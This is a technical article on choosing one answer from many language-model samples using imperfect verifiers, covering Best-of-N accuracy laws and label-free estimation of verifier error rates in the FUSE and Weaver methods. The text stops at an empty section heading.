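# Choosing one answer from many with imperfect verifiers: direct selection by estimated correctness and selection by a classifier fitted on pseudo-labels

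## Picking one answer when the verifier can be wrong

Best-of-N is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model answers the same question N times, with some randomness in each attempt, and a selection rule picks one of the N answers. The rule usually relies on a verifier, a model or program that scores an answer's correctness. Examples include a script that runs unit tests on generated code, a reward model (a network trained to score answer quality), and a second language model prompted to act as a judge.

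A verifier is imperfect if it sometimes scores a wrong answer above a right one. Practically every verifier in use is imperfect, except in a few domains such as proofs that a computer can check line by line. Unit tests can miss edge cases, and checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid responses, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out.

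The method predates the current generation of models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained verifiers to judge solutions. According to OpenAI, the verifiers picked the best of many proposed solutions to each new problem.

With several verifiers, one can turn their scores into an estimated probability that each answer is correct. This estimate is called a pseudo-label because it stands in for a true label that nobody has. The obvious rule is to return the answer with the highest pseudo-label. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead fit a classifier to the pseudo-labels and return the answer it ranks first. Whether this extra step can help depends on what makes any selection rule succeed, which we can work out using a single verifier.

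### Generating a right answer and finding it

Two numbers describe the generator. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N is. On a single question that the model solves with probability p, independent attempts give

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

which climbs fast. Over a whole benchmark it climbs more slowly, because questions differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a good illustration. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves the average problem in a 128-problem sample of the MATH competition benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, Pass@10 would be 96%. The measured value is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

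Users see only the returned answer, and selection accuracy is the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Picking at random achieves Pass@1. Pass@N is the upper limit for every selection rule, since no rule can return a correct answer that the pool does not contain. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) notes that this limit holds without assuming independence and that a stronger verifier can only approach it; raising the limit requires better candidates.

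The simplest selection rule, majority vote, needs no verifier and returns the most common answer in the pool. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of video reasoning, defines the "headroom" for a verifier as Pass@N minus the accuracy of majority vote. This headroom can be very large. Using a public log of 10,000 samples per problem on MATH, Iyengar finds that majority voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers stays near 43% while Pass@N reaches 98%.

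*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains the plateau. As N grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which that answer is right. On the other questions, extra samples push the vote's chance of success towards zero, while Pass@N rises towards one. The paper's measurements come from two released logs. On GSM8K, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Pass@N reaches 1.00 and the vote stops at 0.87. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, with 256 attempts each by the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Pass@N reaches 0.88 and the vote 0.45, and the vote hardly changes after about 64 attempts. The correct answer took more than half of the attempts on only 20% of those problems. On about another 25%, it won without a majority because the wrong attempts were split among different answers.

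Voting can also fail when several different answers are valid. Suppose 60% of attempts are valid but split evenly among four wordings, while the other 40% all give the same invalid answer. The invalid answer wins with 40% of the votes, because each valid wording gets only 15%. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, found this pattern in questions about causal graphs. An invalid answer won outright in 226 of the 576 pools that contained at least one valid answer. A program that checks each candidate against the rules of causal inference scored 42.1% on questions where voting, a reward model and a language-model judge all scored near 30%. This comparison somewhat favors the program, because the benchmark grades answers with the same test the program uses to check them.

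A good verifier can prevent most of the selection errors that majority vote makes. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a learned verifier cut selection error from majority vote's 24.7% to 3.1% with 32 samples. These figures count only prompts whose samples included both right and wrong answers.

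*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) separates three reasons a verifier-based rule can fail, in experiments where models write both the candidate programs and the tests used to judge them. First, the pool may hold no correct program. Second, a correct program may pass and fail exactly the same tests as a wrong one, so no rule using only these tests can tell them apart. Third, the tests may separate them and the rule may still pick badly. To measure the second and third losses, the paper computes the accuracy of an ideal selector that knows the best pattern of test results in each pool but cannot distinguish between programs that share it. With 500 attempts per task, the actual rule fell 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points short of the ideal selector, which fell 5.4 to 18.6 points short of Pass@N. On LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks, 57% of tasks had no correct program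 in the pool. In these experiments, then, the tests' failure to separate programs reduced accuracy more than the rule's bad choices did, and a better rule using the same test results could recover only the smaller loss.

### The ceiling from false acceptances

Take first a verifier that only accepts or rejects, together with a rule that returns a random accepted answer and counts as wrong if the verifier accepts nothing. The verifier's sensitivity is the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. On a question with success probability p, an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability

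a = sensitivity × p

and the verifier accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = a + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Iyengar proves that selection accuracy after N independent attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Accuracy is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, times the chance that it accepts at least one of the N answers. As N grows, that chance approaches one, but precision doesn't change. Even a verifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity accepts as many wrong answers as right ones (9% of samples each) on a question that the model solves one time in ten, so sampling more answers can't raise accuracy above 50%.

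*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that when a model resamples until its code passes the tests, false positives cap its accuracy whatever the compute budget, because resampling does not make a false positive less likely. Hopes were high at the time that this procedure would let a weak model match a strong one.

A verifier's error rates also depend on which model generated the answers. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass the original tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, using a stricter set of tests as the ground truth. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B's programs to 31% for GPT-4o's, and across 17 models it rose almost in step with Pass@1. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, although for reward models the same analysis found that resetting the acceptance threshold for each generator removed the effect.

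Repeating the judge call does not always improve selection. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using a single call changed selection accuracy on MATH-500 by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change added 4.8 points at N = 64. The difference comes from how often the judges make the same mistakes.

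### The exact law for returning the top score

Most verifiers give a score, and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes the standard form of Best-of-N as returning the highest-scoring solution. Iyengar proves an exact law for the accuracy of Best-of-N, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

Sort the scores into ordered bins. For one question, let c_b be the probability that a sampled answer is correct and lands in bin b, and r_b the probability that it lands in bin b at all, right or wrong. The precision of the bin is c_b / r_b. Let R_b be the share of answers that score in bin b or lower. Draw N independent answers. All of them fall in bin b or lower with probability R_b^N, and all of them fall strictly below bin b with probability R_{b−1}^N (zero for the lowest bin). The difference between the two is the probability that b is the highest bin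 with anything in it. The rule then returns an answer from bin b, breaking ties at random. Any answer in that bin is correct with probability c_b / r_b, however many others share the bin with it. Summing over bins gives the selection accuracy:

P_N = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) × (c_b / r_b)

R_b is less than one for every bin below the highest one the generator ever reaches, so its powers tend to zero as N grows. In the limit, only the highest occupied bin contributes, and P_N tends to that bin's precision. With continuous scores, P_N tends to the limit of the precision as the score approaches the upper end of the scale, if that limit exists.

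The law applies to each question separately, and a benchmark figure is the average over questions. The law assumes that attempts at the same question are independent. Bay and Yearick tested a similar assumption by comparing five separate sampling sessions of one model on the same problems. They found a correlation of about 0.0007 between attempts at a given problem, which is effectively zero.

Accuracy can behave strangely. For example, suppose a model solves a question 30% of the time and the verifier sorts its answers as follows.

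| Score bin | Correct | Wrong | All answers | Precision | R_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Top | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

With one answer, accuracy is 0.30. With ten, the highest occupied bin is the low one with probability 0.69^10 ≈ 0.02, the middle one with probability 0.97^10 − 0.69^10 ≈ 0.71, and the top one with probability 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26. Weighting the three precisions by these probabilities gives an accuracy of about 0.60. With a hundred answers, the top bin is occupied 95% of the time, and accuracy falls to about 0.35. Accuracy peaks at N = 9 and approaches 1/3 as N grows. Pass@N is 0.30 with one answer, 0.97 with ten, and almost 1 with a hundred, so nearly all of the failures at large N happen when the pool contains a correct answer.

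A bin that holds 3% of the answers causes the problem. A few wrong answers that the verifier scores very highly do little harm in a small pool, because they seldom appear there, but they determine which answer is selected from a large one.

A cruder use of the same scores would do better here. If we accept every answer in the middle and top bins and return one of them at random, accuracy tends to 0.21 / 0.31, or about 0.68. Picking the top-scoring answer instead gives the precision at the highest scores rather than the average precision of the accepted answers. Iyengar treats which of these is larger as an empirical question to settle for each verifier.

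### Why average measures of a verifier do not settle it

The usual measures of a verifier's quality are averages over all the answers it scores. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity at some cut-off. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines the area under the ROC curve (AUC) as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count half).

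In a slightly altered version of the example, correct answers making up 0.01 of the total move from the middle bin to the top, and wrong answers making up another 0.01 move from the top to the middle. The generator is the same, and 98% of its answers keep their scores.

| | Original verifier | Altered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (cut below the middle bin) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.78 |
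| Selection accuracy, N = 2 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Selection accuracy, N = 10 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Selection accuracy, N = 100 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Limit for large N | 0.33 | 0.67 |

At N = 100, the altered verifier picks a correct answer almost twice as often as the original, even though balanced accuracy is unchanged and AUC barely changes. Selection depends on the order of the highest-scored answers, but both metrics average over all the answers and so mostly reflect the lower-scored ones.

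Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work this out in full generality. Their starting point is the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers that clear a threshold, T, against the share of wrong answers that clear it, F, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. For a given question, they prove, the accuracy of Best-of-N depends only on p and on this curve:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

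and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The quantity ψ(F) is the share of all answers that fall below the threshold. The formula counts failures: the rule returns a particular wrong answer exactly when the other N − 1 all score below it. This is the sum over bins again, for a continuous scale and from the side of the wrong answers. For a perfect verifier T is 1 everywhere, and the formula collapses to Pass@N.

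At N = 2, accuracy equals p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC, so AUC is exactly the right measure for a choice between two answers, which is why the two verifiers above have nearly the same accuracy in the N = 2 row. For large N, accuracy depends only on the slope of the curve at its origin, where the threshold is so strict that almost no answers pass. If the curve starts at zero with slope k, accuracy tends to kp / (kp + 1 − p). In the original example, the top bin holds 3.3% of the correct answers and 2.9% of the wrong ones, so k is about 1.17 and the limit is 1/3.

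Dorner and colleagues also show that accuracy never declines as the number of samples N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the threshold loosens. In the example, accuracy rises and then falls because the curve's slope starts at 1.17 and increases to 5.8 in the middle bin.

Experimenters can infer little about large N from results at small N. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below one, there is another that matches it arbitrarily closely up to a chosen N but whose accuracy then rises to one, and a third that matches it just as closely but whose accuracy then falls to zero. Dorner and colleagues saw a milder form of this in tests with Qwen3 and Llama models as verifiers. Each model scored every answer from 0 to 10 five times, and they used the mean as the score. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers performed almost equally up to N = 3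 and then diverged. Over the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter one performed the same at low compute, and the larger one did better only with more samples.

Iyengar found the same sensitivity when forecasting the accuracy of top-score selection among attempted software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The forecast was 5 points too high when it used the observed extremes of the score distribution, and 7 points too low when it used a normal curve in their place. The AUC that papers commonly report can also overstate how well a verifier selects. In the same data, it was 0.79 pooled over all issues but 0.75 within a single issue, where selection happens. The pooled figure partly reflected the verifier's ability to tell easy issues from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same issue.

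### Averaging several verifiers

The simplest way to combine multiple verifiers is the naive ensemble, which averages their scores without weights and returns the answer with the highest average. Any other method for combining verifiers has to beat both this and majority vote. Lee and colleagues report results for both baselines, using 100 answers per question from two Llama models and up to 33 verifiers.

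| Benchmark and generator | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Naive ensemble | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 8B model | 28.3% | 30.5% | 37.8% | 95.2% |
| GPQA, 70B model | 42.9% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 81.0% |
| MATH500, 8B model | 49.9% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 99.2% |
| MATH500, 70B model | 78.0% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 98.6% |

The naive ensemble beats the vote in every row, but on GPQA it is still more than 20 points below the ceiling. That gap overstates the room for improvement, because GPQA questions have four options and a model that varies its answer will eventually pick the right one. This is presumably why the weaker model has the higher Pass@100.

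An unweighted average works best when the verifiers are about equally good and make unrelated mistakes. This was the case for the nine verifiers that Lee and colleagues used on problems adapted from the shortlist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The average reached 63.8%, compared with 59.7% for the best single verifier and 53.3% for a random pick. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark, the average of seven verifiers reached 51.4%, slightly below the 52.1% expected from a random pick. The average gives poor verifiers the same weight as good ones. Choosing sensible weights requires an estimate of how often each verifier is wrong. The direct way to get this estimate is to compare the verifier's scores with true labels, which do not exist for a new question.

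## How correctness is estimated without true labels

With enough true labels, good weights are easy to find by fitting a logistic regression to the verifiers' scores. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) tried several weighted combinations of 33 verifiers. The combinations beat the naive ensemble by up to 11.2 percentage points when they used every label, but accuracy fell by 20.1% on average when they used labels for only 1% of the data.

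Unlabelled votes also give information about the verifiers' accuracy. If two verifiers make unrelated mistakes, they agree more often than chance only because both their votes depend on whether the answer is correct, so more accurate verifiers agree more often.

### Dawid and Skene's method

Statisticians first faced this problem in medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The same model works for diagnostic tests, according to the documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language. Here, each answer corresponds to a patient and each verifier to a test for correctness.

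The model assumes that each answer has a hidden true label, that each verifier has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, and that the verifiers' mistakes are unrelated once the true label is fixed (conditional independence). The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and estimates each verifier's error rates by counting how often it matches the guess. It then uses these error rates to recompute the probability that each answer is correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

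Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". Each round improves the fit to the votes, but Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) warn in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the procedure often stops at a local optimum, and that the majority vote is a bad starting point when it is inaccurate.

The model suits correctness better than it suits quality in general. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when language-model judges rate a continuous quality, sorting items into classes leaves an error that does not shrink as the number of items grows.

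### Recovering accuracy from covariances

Parisi and colleagues avoid the iteration by working with the covariances between verifiers. Write verifier i's vote v_i as +1 if it accepts an answer and −1 if it rejects it, and write the true label y as +1 for correct and −1 for wrong. Let b be the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is the class imbalance, and it equals 2p − 1 on a question that the model solves with probability p. Let π_i be the verifier's balanced accuracy, the mean of its sensitivity and specificity. Its average vote on answers with label y is

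E[v_i | y] = (sensitivity_i − specificity_i) + (2π_i − 1) × y.

Under conditional independence, y is the only thing that makes two verifiers' votes vary together. The variance of y is 1 − b², so the covariance between verifiers i and j is

C_ij = (1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1) = u_i × u_j, where u_i = √(1 − b²) × (2π_i − 1).

The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix equal those of the rank-one matrix uuᵀ, where the vector u has one entry per verifier. The diagonal holds each verifier's own variance, which follows a different formula, so the method ignores it. Each covariance gives one equation, so three verifiers give three equations in three unknowns, but with more verifiers there are more equations than unknowns, and the method looks for the u that fits them best.

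For example, suppose half the answers to a question are correct, so b = 0. Three verifiers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and each is as good at accepting correct answers as at rejecting wrong ones. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of answers. The first and third agree on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. Since every verifier accepts half the answers, each covariance is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate: 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. From these three numbers alone we can compute

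u_1 = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8

and then u_2 = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4 and u_3 = 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. With b = 0, accuracy is (1 + u) / 2, which returns 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.

The values −0.8, −0.4 and −0.2 fit the votes equally well, because swapping the true labels "correct" and "wrong" changes no vote. These values describe verifiers that are wrong more often than right. The usual solution is to assume that more than half of the verifiers are better than random.

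### Recovering the share of correct answers

The covariances give u, which mixes balanced accuracy with b. For example, u = 0.64 could mean a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on a question where half the answers are correct, or 0.90 on one where 80% are. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, separate the two by looking at verifiers three at a time. For each answer, take how far each of the three votes lies from that verifier's mean vote, and multiply the three differences. If the three verifiers are conditionally independent, the average of this product is

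C_ijk = −2b(1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(2π_k − 1) = α × u_i × u_j × u_k, where α = −2b / √(1 − b²).

The factor −2b(1 − b²) is the third central moment of y, which measures how lopsided the mix of correct and wrong answers is. It is zero at b = 0, as in the example. Since u is already known, a least-squares fit over all triplets gives α, and solving for b gives

b = −α / √(4 + α²).

Each verifier's mean vote, μ_i, then separates sensitivity from specificity. Averaging the first equation above over y gives μ_i = (sensitivity_i − specificity_i) + b(2π_i − 1). This yields the difference between the two rates, and π_i yields their sum, so

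sensitivity_i = ½ × (1 + μ_i + u_i × √((1 − b)/(1 + b)))

specificity_i = ½ × (1 − μ_i + u_i × √((1 + b)/(1 − b))).

If 20% of a question's answers are correct (b = −0.6), a verifier with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9 accepts 24% of them, so μ = −0.52 and u = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. From these values, the formulas recover the sensitivity of 0.8 and the specificity of 0.9. The April 2026 preprint of *FUSE* prints the first square root in both formulas, which would make the specificity 1.32. This is evidently a misprint, since Jaffe and colleagues prove the specificity formula with the second root, as above.

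Estimating u requires only that each pair of verifiers be conditionally independent, while estimating b from third moments requires that each set of three be conditionally independent. Jaffe and colleagues also give an alternative that tries many values of b and keeps the one that makes the observed votes most likely. This was more accurate in their simulations, but it assumes that all verifiers are jointly independent.

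### From error rates to a pseudo-label

Once we know the verifiers' error rates, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an answer is correct. We multiply the probabilities of the observed votes for a correct answer, do the same for a wrong one, and weight the two products by the shares of correct and wrong answers. The results for the three verifiers in the example are as follows.

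| Votes | Probability if correct | Probability if wrong | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0.378 | 0.012 | 0.97 |
| + + − | 0.252 | 0.018 | 0.93 |
| + − + | 0.162 | 0.028 | 0.85 |
| + − − | 0.108 | 0.042 | 0.72 |
| − + + | 0.042 | 0.108 | 0.28 |
| − + − | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.15 |
| − − + | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.07 |
| − − − | 0.012 | 0.378 | 0.03 |

An answer that only the best verifier accepts has a pseudo-label of 0.72, and one that only the other two accept has 0.28. The naive ensemble would rank the second answer higher because it has two of the three votes.

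The same calculation looks simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. An acceptance adds log(sensitivity / (1 − specificity)) and a rejection adds log((1 − sensitivity) / specificity). Half the difference between these two amounts is the weight on the vote, and half their sum is a constant:

weight_i = ½ × log[ sensitivity_i × specificity_i / ((1 − sensitivity_i)(1 − specificity_i)) ]

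constant_i = ½ × log[ sensitivity_i × (1 − sensitivity_i) / (specificity_i × (1 − specificity_i)) ].

The log-odds that an answer is correct are the sum of weight × vote + constant over the verifiers, plus log((1 + b)/(1 − b)) for the share of correct answers. In the example, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, so the first verifier's vote outweighs the other two combined. Apart from an overall factor of two, these weights and constants match those of Jaffe and colleagues, whose rule leaves out the term for the share of correct answers. The *FUSE* preprint gives the same expression for both the constant and the weight. That can't be right for the weight, because any verifier whose sensitivity equals its specificity would get a weight of log 1 = 0, however accurate it was.

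Parisi and colleagues had used u itself as the weights, an approximation that works when all verifiers are close to random. In the example, this approximation gives the best verifier too little influence, because it weights the verifiers 4 : 2 : 1 when the exact ratio is about 5.4 : 2.1 : 1. Jaffe and colleagues compared the two sets of weights using ten classifiers that separated gamma rays from background in 19,000 telescope records. The exact weights improved balanced accuracy by about 2%, and both methods clearly beat majority voting.

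Multiplying the probabilities of all the votes assumes joint independence, which is stronger than independence within every triplet. Suppose four verifiers are each right 80% of the time. If they were jointly independent, all four would be wrong on 0.16% of answers. We can raise this to 0.80% and adjust the other combinations so that any three of the verifiers are still independent. Suppose also that half the answers are correct and that all four verifiers accept a particular answer. The product formula gives a 0.4% chance that this answer is wrong, but the true chance is 1.9%.

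Lee and colleagues call joint independence empirically untestable. It could be tested in principle, because it restricts how often each combination of votes can occur. But 33 binary verifiers have about 8.6 billion possible combinations, and a question has perhaps 100 answers, which is too few to estimate how often each combination occurs.

### How FUSE builds its pseudo-labels

FUSE, the method of Lee and colleagues, estimates the error rates separately for each question, using only the N answers to that question. When they applied the procedure of Jaffe and colleagues directly to language-model verifiers, it did worse than the naive ensemble in seven of ten settings. FUSE still uses that procedure to estimate the error rates but changes the steps before and after it.

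Before estimating anything, FUSE turns each verifier's scores into votes by choosing a threshold for that verifier. It chooses the thresholds so that the votes come as close as possible to triplet independence, which it can measure without labels. If every triplet is independent, dividing a third-order covariance by a second-order one gives

C_ijk / C_ij = α × u_k.

The right-hand side does not depend on i or j, so for a given verifier k, the ratio must be the same whichever pair of other verifiers we use. FUSE computes the variance of the ratio across pairs (counting each triplet once) and sums these variances over the verifiers. The total is zero under triplet independence. FUSE then adjusts one threshold at a time to make the total as small as it can.

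A large total shows that triplet independence fails, but a small one doesn't show that it holds. The test needs at least four verifiers, because three give only one ratio. It also fails when half the answers are correct and the verifiers' mistakes are symmetric between correct and wrong answers. All third-order covariances are then zero however the verifiers depend on each other, and even two copies of the same verifier would pass. Thresholds so extreme that every answer gets the same vote would also make the total zero, so the search has to exclude them.

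With the thresholds fixed, FUSE estimates b and each verifier's sensitivity and specificity from the formulas above. By default, it then drops any verifier whose estimated balanced accuracy is below one half. Lee and colleagues describe the motivation for this step as informal but found that it reliably improved performance. The step does not help on a question that misleads most of the verifiers, because FUSE then chooses the wrong sign for u. The few good verifiers appear to be worse than random, so FUSE drops them, and the remaining verifiers' pseudo-labels favour wrong answers.

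In the last step, FUSE applies Bayes' rule to the votes of every set of three verifiers, as in the table, and averages the resulting probabilities. This average, which covers 5,456 triplets when there are 33 verifiers, replaces the product over all verifiers. FUSE uses it as the pseudo-label and then fits a classifier to it.

Averaging the triplet estimates limits the error when many verifiers share a mistake, because each estimate combines only three votes and the average can't be more extreme than the most extreme estimate. But the average is not the probability of correctness given all the votes, even if the verifiers are independent and their estimated error rates are exactly right. Each of m verifiers appears in only 3/m of the triplets, so one excellent verifier has limited influence.

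Suppose that half the answers are correct and that nine independent verifiers judge them, one with accuracy 0.99 and eight with accuracy 0.6. The best verifier accepts answer A and rejects answer B, while the other eight reject A and accept B. Using all nine votes together, the probability of being correct is 0.79 for A and 0.21 for B. Averaging the probabilities computed from each triplet of verifiers instead gives 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B, because two thirds of the triplets leave out the best verifier. If these averages are used as pseudo-labels, selecting the answer with the highest one returns B.

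Lee and colleagues also tried averaging verifiers' scores within groups before forming triplets, so that each triplet draws on more than three verifiers. They found that simple averaging over triplets worked better unless there were many verifiers.

### Weaver: a few labels and joint independence

Weaver, the method of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses labels for about 1% of a benchmark, or five to ten questions. It uses these labels to get the share of correct answers, which FUSE has to infer from third moments. The labels also help set the thresholds that turn scores into votes.

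Weaver also drops verifiers that give nearly every answer the same vote. For example, if between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, it drops any verifier that accepts fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them. In one test on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, dropping near-constant verifiers raised selection accuracy from 52.0% to 72.7%.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, Weaver considers every pair of verifiers and every combination of their votes. If p is the share of correct answers, independence implies that both verifiers accept an answer with probability

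p × sensitivity_i × sensitivity_j + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity_i) × (1 − specificity_j)

and similar formulas hold for the other three combinations. Weaver adjusts the error rates by gradient descent until these predictions match the observed frequencies as closely as possible. Because the labels supply p, this step needs only pairwise independence, just as u did above. The next step needs joint independence, because Weaver multiplies the probabilities of all the votes to get the probability that each answer is correct.

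It then returns the answer with the highest probability. This is direct argmax: no classifier comes between the pseudo-label and the choice. (The paper does train a small model to imitate the pseudo-labels, but to save computation.)

By default, Weaver estimates one set of error rates for the whole benchmark, while FUSE estimates a new set for each question, though it can also pool questions. Pooling gives each estimate more data but assumes that a verifier is equally reliable on easy and hard questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that reliability varied considerably between questions. When they split questions into difficulty groups and tuned the thresholds within each, Weaver's average accuracy on answers from the 8B Llama model rose from 70.0% to 74.8%. They used true labels to form the groups, so the gain assumes the difficulty is known in advance. With the 70B model's answers,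 splitting the questions into more groups mostly reduced accuracy.

Pooling answers from different questions can also make two verifiers' votes correlated, even if their mistakes are unrelated within each question. This happens when both verifiers are more lenient on the same questions.

### Too few answers

The moment method gives exact results only with unlimited data. With N answers, the error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and Jaffe and colleagues point out that the error would shrink at the same rate if b were estimated from true labels. Their telescope data had 19,000 items, whereas FUSE has 50 or 100 answers per question in the published experiments.

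Parisi and colleagues give a formula for the variance of an estimated covariance, which we can apply to the three verifiers with accuracies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The covariance between the two weaker verifiers is 0.08, and its estimate from 100 answers has a standard deviation of 0.10. The estimate is negative about one time in five, and the equation for u_1 then has no solution. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the covariance would take about 15,500 answers.

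The third-order covariances are less reliable. Even if we knew u exactly, one standard deviation of noise in a third-order covariance would move the estimated share of correct answers from its true value of 50% to 19% or 81%. More verifiers help, because 33 of them provide 528 covariances and 5,456 third-order covariances for estimating 33 values of u and a single b. But all of these come from the same 100 answers, so their errors don't fully average out.

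Estimation is even more difficult on hard questions, where few answers are correct. All the covariances contain the factor 1 − b², which falls from 1 when half the answers are correct to 0.36 when 10% are and 0.19 when 5% are. The verifiers' agreement therefore carries less information when a random pick would usually fail. For the 8B Llama model, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that at most 10% of the answers were correct on 28.5% of GPQA questions.

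### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

Dependence can do more damage than noise, and collecting more answers does not reduce it. Return to the three verifiers, and suppose that the second and third share some of their mistakes, so that they agree on 66% of answers instead of 54%. Their individual accuracies are still 0.7 and 0.6, and the first verifier remains independent of both. The covariances are now 0.32, 0.16 and 0.32, and the method computes

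u_1 = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.32) = 0.4

followed by u_2 = 0.8 and u_3 = 0.4. It concludes that the accuracies are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, and so ranks the second verifier above the first. An answer that only the first verifier accepts gets a pseudo-label of 0.10, although its true probability of being correct is 0.77. The method mistakes shared errors for shared accuracy. And because there are only three verifiers, FUSE's statistic cannot detect the problem.

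*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts as reasons language-model judges err together, and warns that methods which assume independence count the same agreement more than once. Lee and colleagues found two clusters among their seven verifiers for Humanity's Last Exam. One contained two weaker open models, and the other contained four stronger models (DeepSeek-V3.2 and three from OpenAI, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b). On the mathematics olympiad problems, the correlations were all mild.

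Lee and colleagues examined verifiers from the collection that Weaver used and found large correlations among the reward models, even after fixing the true label. Some were positive and others negative, so an average close to zero can conceal them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation between scores of only about 0.03, which they take as a sign of diversity. Some of the dependence is built in, because the list of 33 verifiers has three entries for a single reward model from the Qwen family, labelled "avg", "max" and "min".

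Parisi and colleagues analysed an extreme case, a "cartel" of classifiers that all follow some target other than the truth. In our setting, for example, several judges might all favour long answers. The covariances between cartel members depend on how closely they follow their target, even if it has little to do with correctness. The covariance matrix then has rank two instead of one. Parisi and colleagues show that weighting votes by the matrix's leading eigenvector is robust to a small enough cartel, but the votes alone cannot identify which group is following the truth.

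Some later methods try to model the dependence between classifiers directly. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning Through Deep Energy-based Models* (Maymon, Buznah and Shaham, 2026) trains a neural network on the unlabelled votes. The network may be able to represent complex dependence, but the paper's theoretical guarantees cover only conditionally independent classifiers.

### Turning scores into votes

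Both FUSE and Weaver reduce each verifier's score to a yes or no before computing pseudo-labels, because the equations for u and b provide only a verifier's average score on correct and on wrong answers. Bayes' rule needs the probability of each possible score, which these averages determine for a yes-or-no vote but not for a continuous score. The equations themselves also hold for continuous scores, as Lee and colleagues show.

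An answer just above the threshold gets the same vote as one far above it, even though differences among the highest-scored answers can decide which one is selected. Ties also become common when there are few verifiers. Three binary verifiers can produce only eight different pseudo-labels, so many of the 100 answers to a question must share one.

When true labels were available for training, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that logistic regression on the original scores beat logistic regression on votes by 2.9 to 6.4 percentage points across five benchmarks. For Weaver, though, they found that turning scores into votes gave better selection than the other calibration methods they tried. Lee and colleagues also argue that this conversion is not always harmful, because it can make a verifier's signal more decisive. For instance, a reward model whose scores all lie between 0.48 and 0.52 might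 still separate right answers from wrong ones, and a well-placed threshold turns that small difference into a clear vote.

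## When the two selection rules agree and when they can differ

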